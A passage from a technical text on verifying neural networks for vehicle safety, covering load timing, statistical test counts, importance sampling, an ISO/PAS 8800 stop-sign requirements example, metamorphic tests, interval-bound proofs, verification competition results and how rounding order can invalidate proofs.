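Timing is the hardest part, because programs with separate memory areas still share access to the memory chips. In *PairSight*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave two networks separate processor cores on a server GPU, but the networks still shared a cache and the main memory. Some operations took more than twice as long, depending on what ran beside them. Vehicle chips may be more prone to such delays, since sensors often use the same memory. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) explains that bursts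 of sensor data can stall a network even when the memory has enough capacity on average.

The team should therefore measure the network's execution time while the other programs and sensors load the memory as heavily as the design permits. Average times are a poor guide to the slowest runs. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework* (2026) cites driving networks whose slowest 1% of runs took at least 3.3 times the average. If the measured times leave too little margin before the deadline, the operating system has to limit the other programs' memory traffic or stop them while the network runs. The watchdog is still necessary because testing under load may miss the worst case.

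## Verifying the network's behaviour as a whole

A network's outputs can be wrong even when its inputs and inference code are correct, because training may have produced the wrong function. To find a fault such as the factor of 0.5 instead of 2 for h2, a team has to compare the network's outputs with requirements. It can run tests, check relations between outputs, or try to prove that a requirement holds for a whole range of inputs.

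### How many tests are enough

Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues note in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (2025) that ISO 26262 prescribes development and verification methods for software rather than setting a failure rate. ISO/PAS 8800 treats machine learning differently. O'Brien quotes a note in its Clause 12 that the analysis of requirements "relies on statistical tests".

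If a network fails on a share p of all inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 independent, representative tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The documentation of reliability, a Python library, gives the exact number of tests as 2,995. In general, the upper limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n, so showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million such tests.

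If one test fails, the team needs about 4,740 tests in total to make the same claim. But in a safety project, the team would usually retrain the network after a failure. The count starts again at zero, because the retrained network computes a different function. The team also needs new test data. If it keeps retraining until the network passes the same 3,000 tests, it has selected a network that suits those tests, and passing them no longer supports the 0.1% claim.

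Independent samples are hard to get from video. At 20 images per second, 3,000 successive images cover two and a half minutes of driving and may show the same few pedestrians. Counting encounters with different pedestrians is safer than counting images, but it makes the test much more expensive.

### When the tests do not match the road

Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 tests took place in fog, and the network passed them all. Thirty passes are compatible with a failure rate in fog of up to 9.5%. If the car then drives in a region where 10% of encounters happen in fog, the overall failure rate could be almost 1%. That is ten times the limit that the team calculated, correctly, for a region where 1% of encounters happen in fog.

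In O'Brien's general formula, the failure rate on the road is the sum, over all driving conditions, of the failure rate in each condition multiplied by how often that condition occurs. The team can test rare conditions more often than they occur on the road, then use the formula to correct for this. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes this method, called importance sampling, which weights each test result according to how likely the scenario is in operation.

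For example, the team could run 1,500 tests in fog and 1,500 in clear weather. If 15 of the fog tests fail and all the clear-weather tests pass, the raw failure rate is 0.5%. But fog makes up half of the tests and only 10% of the encounters, so each fog result gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The estimated failure rate on the road is 15 × 0.2 / 3,000 = 0.1%. If fog's true share of encounters is 20%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%, so its accuracy depends on how accurately the team knows that share.

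The weights also can't correct for a condition nobody thought of, because a scenario without any tests adds nothing to the sum. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses self-driving cars as its example, argues that machine learning can make failure probabilities even harder to estimate than for conventional systems.

### BSI's stop-sign example

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the specification for a network that detects traffic signs. BSI, the British standards body, published the example. It starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this number, the frame rate and the distance the vehicle needs to stop, engineers derive three safety requirements:

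- **SR1:** The network detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the network shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** The detected position is within 1.2 m of the true one.

The wording of SR2 is ambiguous. It probably means that the network must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but a tester could also read it as forbidding only false detections made with more than 99% confidence. The team has to settle which meaning applies first, because ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case.

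SR1 has a different weakness, because a network can meet it while missing some signs in every image. A car at 50 km/h takes almost six seconds to cover 80 m, so a camera recording 20 images per second takes about 115 images of the sign. A miss rate of 5% per image would hardly matter if misses were independent, but a branch in front of a sign can hide it in every image. A network that detects 95 of 100 signs in all images and the other five in none still meets the 95% requirement, and the car drives past one stop sign in 20. The team should therefore also set a limit on missed signs.

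The engineers then translate the safety requirements into terms that suit training. The first machine learning requirement is a detection score (mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second is that the network reaches this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins notes that the team has to justify why 0.90 is enough for SR1 to SR3. This justification matters because a detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90 but violates SR1.

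The assurance argument grows with each step:

| Step | Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | SR1 to SR3 make missed and false detections rare enough | Analysis of the vehicle, its braking distance and its surroundings |
| Machine learning requirements | An mAP of 0.90 in all listed conditions satisfies SR1 to SR3 | Comparison of errors in the image with errors in metres |
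| Data | The images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Checks against five data requirements, samples of the labels |
| Model | The chosen network offers the best trade-off between missed and false detections | Development log, internal test on 20% of the images |
| Verification | The network meets its requirements on new data | Separate data set, created by people outside the development team |

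The data step is the least convincing. The system is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images, with 43 classes of sign, come from Germany. The team removes signs that don't exist in the UK, which satisfies the requirement that all signs in the images be found on UK roads. But this doesn't add missing British signs, and the images were still taken from a car driving on the right.

Another data requirement is that the dataset include samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other three conditions have three each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If all of them were viable and the images were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 30 images, or less than one per class of sign. The team fills gaps with synthetic images, such as artificial rain, and checks a random sample of those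 made with generative AI.

The separate verification data set contains additional images at the extremes of each range and images of difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The chosen network keeps its mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Haze is a computed substitute for fog, so the team still has to establish what visibility in metres a level of 0.5 represents. Until then, the team can't use the result to show that the network meets the stated aim of being no worse in fog than a competent human driver.

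The example assumes that the team deals elsewhere with faults in the execution platform, so a complete argument also needs the checks of execution order, buffers and interfaces. ISO/PAS 8800 links these checks to the example's argument by requiring the team to evaluate differences between the development environment and the vehicle's hardware and software.

### Testing relations between outputs

The tests described so far need a correct answer for every input, which people usually have to supply by labelling images. A team can avoid some of this work with metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs relate to each other as they should. For example, if a slightly darker copy of an image makes a pedestrian disappear from the output, at least one of the two results is wrong. The team can run such tests on any recorded driving data without labelling it.

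Suppose a requirement for the small network states that raising x2 must not lower y once x1 + x2 is at least 1. The following table tests this with two inputs:

| Input | y with the correct factor, 2 | y with the wrong factor, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.7) | 1 | −0.05 |
| Relation holds | yes | no |

The pair reveals the wrong factor, and the tester doesn't need to know that y should be 1. A test set with full coverage of nodes and patterns can miss this error. But not every relation reveals it. Raising x1 never lowers y in either version of the network, so a test of that relation would pass in both.

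A relation can also connect two outputs of the same run. Scholz and colleagues describe a motor controller whose network estimates the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.6, their squares add up to 0.72, so at least one estimate is wrong. But 0.6 and 0.8 pass the check even if the rotor is at a completely different angle.

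Relation tests complement labelled tests but can't replace them, because a network that never detects pedestrians gives the same answer for an image and its darkened copy, and so passes. The relation also has to be true for the objects being tested. Mirroring an image should mirror the positions of the pedestrians in it, but it also turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow, so the arrow's correct label changes.

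### Proving a requirement with interval bounds

Tests cannot cover every input in a range, because even two inputs between 0 and 1 have far too many possible values. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in the range. The simplest method is the interval calculation used in a range check.

Suppose the alert must sound whenever x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The calculation goes through the small network in the usual order:

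| Value | Smallest possible | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7 |
| h3 = ReLU(x2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| y = h1 + 2·h2 − h3 | 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.7 + 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.7 |

Since y is at least 0.3, it is always above 0, which proves that the network raises the alert for every input in the range. With the wrong factor of 0.5, the lower bound would be 0.3 + 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.15, so the proof would fail. A search would then find the input (0.9, 0.6), for which the faulty network outputs −0.05 and raises no alert. The proof attempt reveals the training fault because it starts from a requirement on the output.

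As in the range check, the bounds are safe but too wide. For these inputs, all three hidden nodes are active, so the formulas reduce to y = 3·x1 − 2, and the true range is 0.7 to 1.3. The lower bound of 0.3 combines the smallest h1, at x2 = 0.6, with the smallest h2, at x2 = 0.4. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem.

Wide bounds can make a true statement unprovable. If x2 may range from 0.3 to 0.7, the true range of y stays the same, but the computed lower bound falls to 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting the range at x2 = 0.5 fixes this, because the lower bound is 0.3 in each half. Many verification tools split the problem in this way, using a method called branch and bound. They also carry formulas such as 3·x1 − 2 through the network instead of plain intervals, to keep track of some of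 the dependencies.

The bounds get looser with depth because every layer starts from the previous layer's bounds and again treats its inputs as independent. For example, a layer with two inputs, u and v, might compute (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, with constants added to keep both sums positive so that ReLU changes nothing. Two such layers in a row give u/2 and v/2 plus constants, so the true ranges halve. The interval calculation doesn't account for the terms partly cancelling, so its ranges keep their full width. After 20 such layers, the bounds are 2^10 = 1,024 times too wide.

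An exact method avoids this looseness but can take very long, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives guidance on using such methods for neural networks in general, not specifically those in cars. It describes three steps: model the system mathematically, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A team should record an inconclusive result as such, because it is neither a pass nor a failure.

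ISO/IEC 24029-2 also distinguishes local from global properties. A local property concerns one sample and the inputs close to it, such as one image of a car and all copies rotated by up to 5 degrees. ISO/IEC warns that a guarantee for one sample doesn't extend to others. A global property covers all permitted inputs, but it is hard to state for images because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. It is easier to state for the distance check, since an engineer can write down which distances and speeds are possible.

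The requirement to state the domain, the set of inputs for which the property holds, may be the most useful part for a safety argument. A claim that a network is "robust" has little value without a stated domain. The team also has to choose the type of property, such as stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input varies, or sensitivity, which concerns how much the output changes.

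### What current tools can prove

The annual competition for verification tools shows how far these methods reach. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 25 sets of problems. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on 30 sets with 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied widely between types of network:

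| Network | Size | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detection (YOLO) | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
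| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameters are the weights and constants. The result for VGGNet16 shows that size alone doesn't prevent verification. But the verification problems for this network concern small changes to individual images, in some cases to a single pixel, so the proofs cover a tiny part of what a camera can record.

The results for the traffic sign networks are the most worrying for a car maker. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly. In each of the 45 problems, the tools had to determine whether any small change to the pixels of a given image could alter the label. No tool proved the label stable in any of them, and α,β-CROWN found a change that altered it in 36. This shows that high accuracy in tests is no evidence of stability, but it doesn't mean that the networks fail often, because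 most of these changes would probably never occur on a road. The networks may also be untypical because their weights are restricted to −1 and 1.

The object detection result looks better, but the team that designed the problems replaced most of YOLO with a much smaller network. A 640 × 640 image, as in the braking example, has about 150 times as many pixels as that network's input. The property is also weak. It requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object, so a proof wouldn't establish that the box is in the right place.

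Some problems, such as those for an adaptive cruise control network, are closer to a safety requirement. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of these, proving 34 and finding counterexamples for 16. The tools can also handle relations between outputs. In 50 problems about whether the outputs of the ACAS Xu networks move consistently in one direction, four tools found a counterexample every time. Relation tests on such a network would also have a good chance of failing if the testers chose suitable inputs.

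These competition problems concern the network alone. Braking changes the car's next camera image, so a proof about one output doesn't show that the car stops in time. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a separate competition for networks inside a controlled system.

The tools can be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 94 times. An incorrect proof is harder to notice than an incorrect counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. For 200 problems about small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs, while the next best tool reported 123. No one can tell from the scores whether ACT was better at these problems or some of its proofs were wrong, because the competition doesn't yet require proofs that another program can check. A team that relies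 on such a tool should include it in the tool assessment under Part 8 of ISO 26262. Running a second, independently developed tool is a reasonable precaution.

### Whether a proof survives a change of summation order

The interval calculation for the small network used exact arithmetic, but the vehicle's processor rounds, and its rounding depends on the order of additions. Szász and colleagues proved that if this order can vary freely, there are always inputs for which interval bounds contain the exact result but miss a result that the deployed program can produce. They also showed that several more advanced methods have the same weakness.

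The earlier example with three significant digits illustrates the theorem. A tool that computes h2 as x1 + (x2 − 1) gives the exact output, 0.001, as both the lower and the upper bound and confirms the alert. A program in the car that adds x1 and x2 first gets −0.007 and does not raise the alert.

If the tool follows the program's order and rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, the sum x1 + x2 = 1.144 becomes the interval from 1.14 to 1.15. The bounds for y are then −0.007 and 0.013, which contain both the exact output and the program's output. The tool can't prove the alert, which is the right answer for this program.

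A tool could try to cover all summation orders by finding the one that gives the smallest result. Szász and colleagues showed that sorting the terms from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always find that order. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

They also tested ten configurations of well-known tools on networks built to behave differently in different environments. Every configuration confirmed as safe at least one network that could behave unsafely when deployed. This result shows that a malicious supplier could build such a network, but it doesn't measure how often an honestly trained network goes wrong. A team that buys a finished network from a supplier therefore has more reason to worry than one that trained its own. For a network with a comfortable margin, such as y ≥ 0.3, rounding in single precision is very unlikely to change the alert.

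There are three replies to the theorem, and each depends on the inference code.

Szász and colleagues prove that the interval bounds also hold for the deployed program if the order of additions within each sum is fixed and the tool follows it with the same precision and rounding. The team therefore needs to know that order, and it has to repeat the verification if a new compiler or library changes it.

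**Bounded rounding.** Without knowing the order of the additions, the team can calculate the largest rounding error that any order could cause and prove that y exceeds this error instead of 0. For a sum of n numbers, the error is at most (n − 1) · u · S, where u is the largest relative rounding error of one addition and S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound in single precision is 999 × 6 × 10^−8 × 10, or about 0.0006. The team also has to include the rounding in the products and carry the errors through all later layers, so the bound can become large in a deep network.

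Integer sums give the same result in any order as long as they don't overflow or saturate. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers with a bounded rounding error as a promising way to obtain proofs that hold in deployment. The proof must then cover the integer network, including the conversion of its sums to outputs.

Integer arithmetic is probably the most practical choice for a small network on an embedded processor, while bounded rounding suits a GPU whose execution order nobody controls. In either case, the tailoring record should state which arithmetic the proof assumes.

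The competition's organisers had the same difficulty. A counterexample close to the limit can be valid in one program and invalid in another, so Ladner and colleagues now check every counterexample with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If a counterexample meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its points, but tools that reported a proof keep theirs too. The cruise control problems seem to include such a case, because two tools found 17 counterexamples, one more than α,β-CROWN, which had solved all 50 problems. At least one problem therefore has both a proof and a counterexample, and no tool lost points for it.

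### Whether the requirements describe the road

All these methods check a network against requirements or data, so none of them can show that the requirements and data describe the road adequately. If the requirement for the small network should have covered x1 up to 1.3, the proof for x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 is still correct, but it doesn't apply when x1 is 1.2.

The stop-sign example lists six conditions, and snow isn't among them. A network could pass every test in the example and still fail when snow covers half of a sign, unless the tests for obscured signs happen to include similar cases. The 95% statistical confidence doesn't help, because it applies only to the population from which the team drew its tests. A proof applies to an even narrower set of inputs. It covers all small changes to the pixels of an image, but nobody can describe "a pedestrian with an umbrella" as a range of pixel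 values.

O'Brien also asks whether there is enough training data, whether it covers the whole operating domain, and whether the car will drive in situations that match it. She recommends identifying the factors that most affect the network's behaviour and checking that both the training and the test data cover their full range. This makes checking coverage manageable, but the people who list the factors may still overlook one.

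A second group can reduce this risk by writing its own list of conditions before it sees the first list. The team can also compare the list with accident reports and with recordings from the countries where it will sell the car. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the manufacturer to identify and evaluate safety-related events after the launch. If an event involves a condition missing from the list, the team has to change the requirement, the test data and the domain of any proof, as well as retrain the network. Otherwise, the next network could pass the same incomplete tests.
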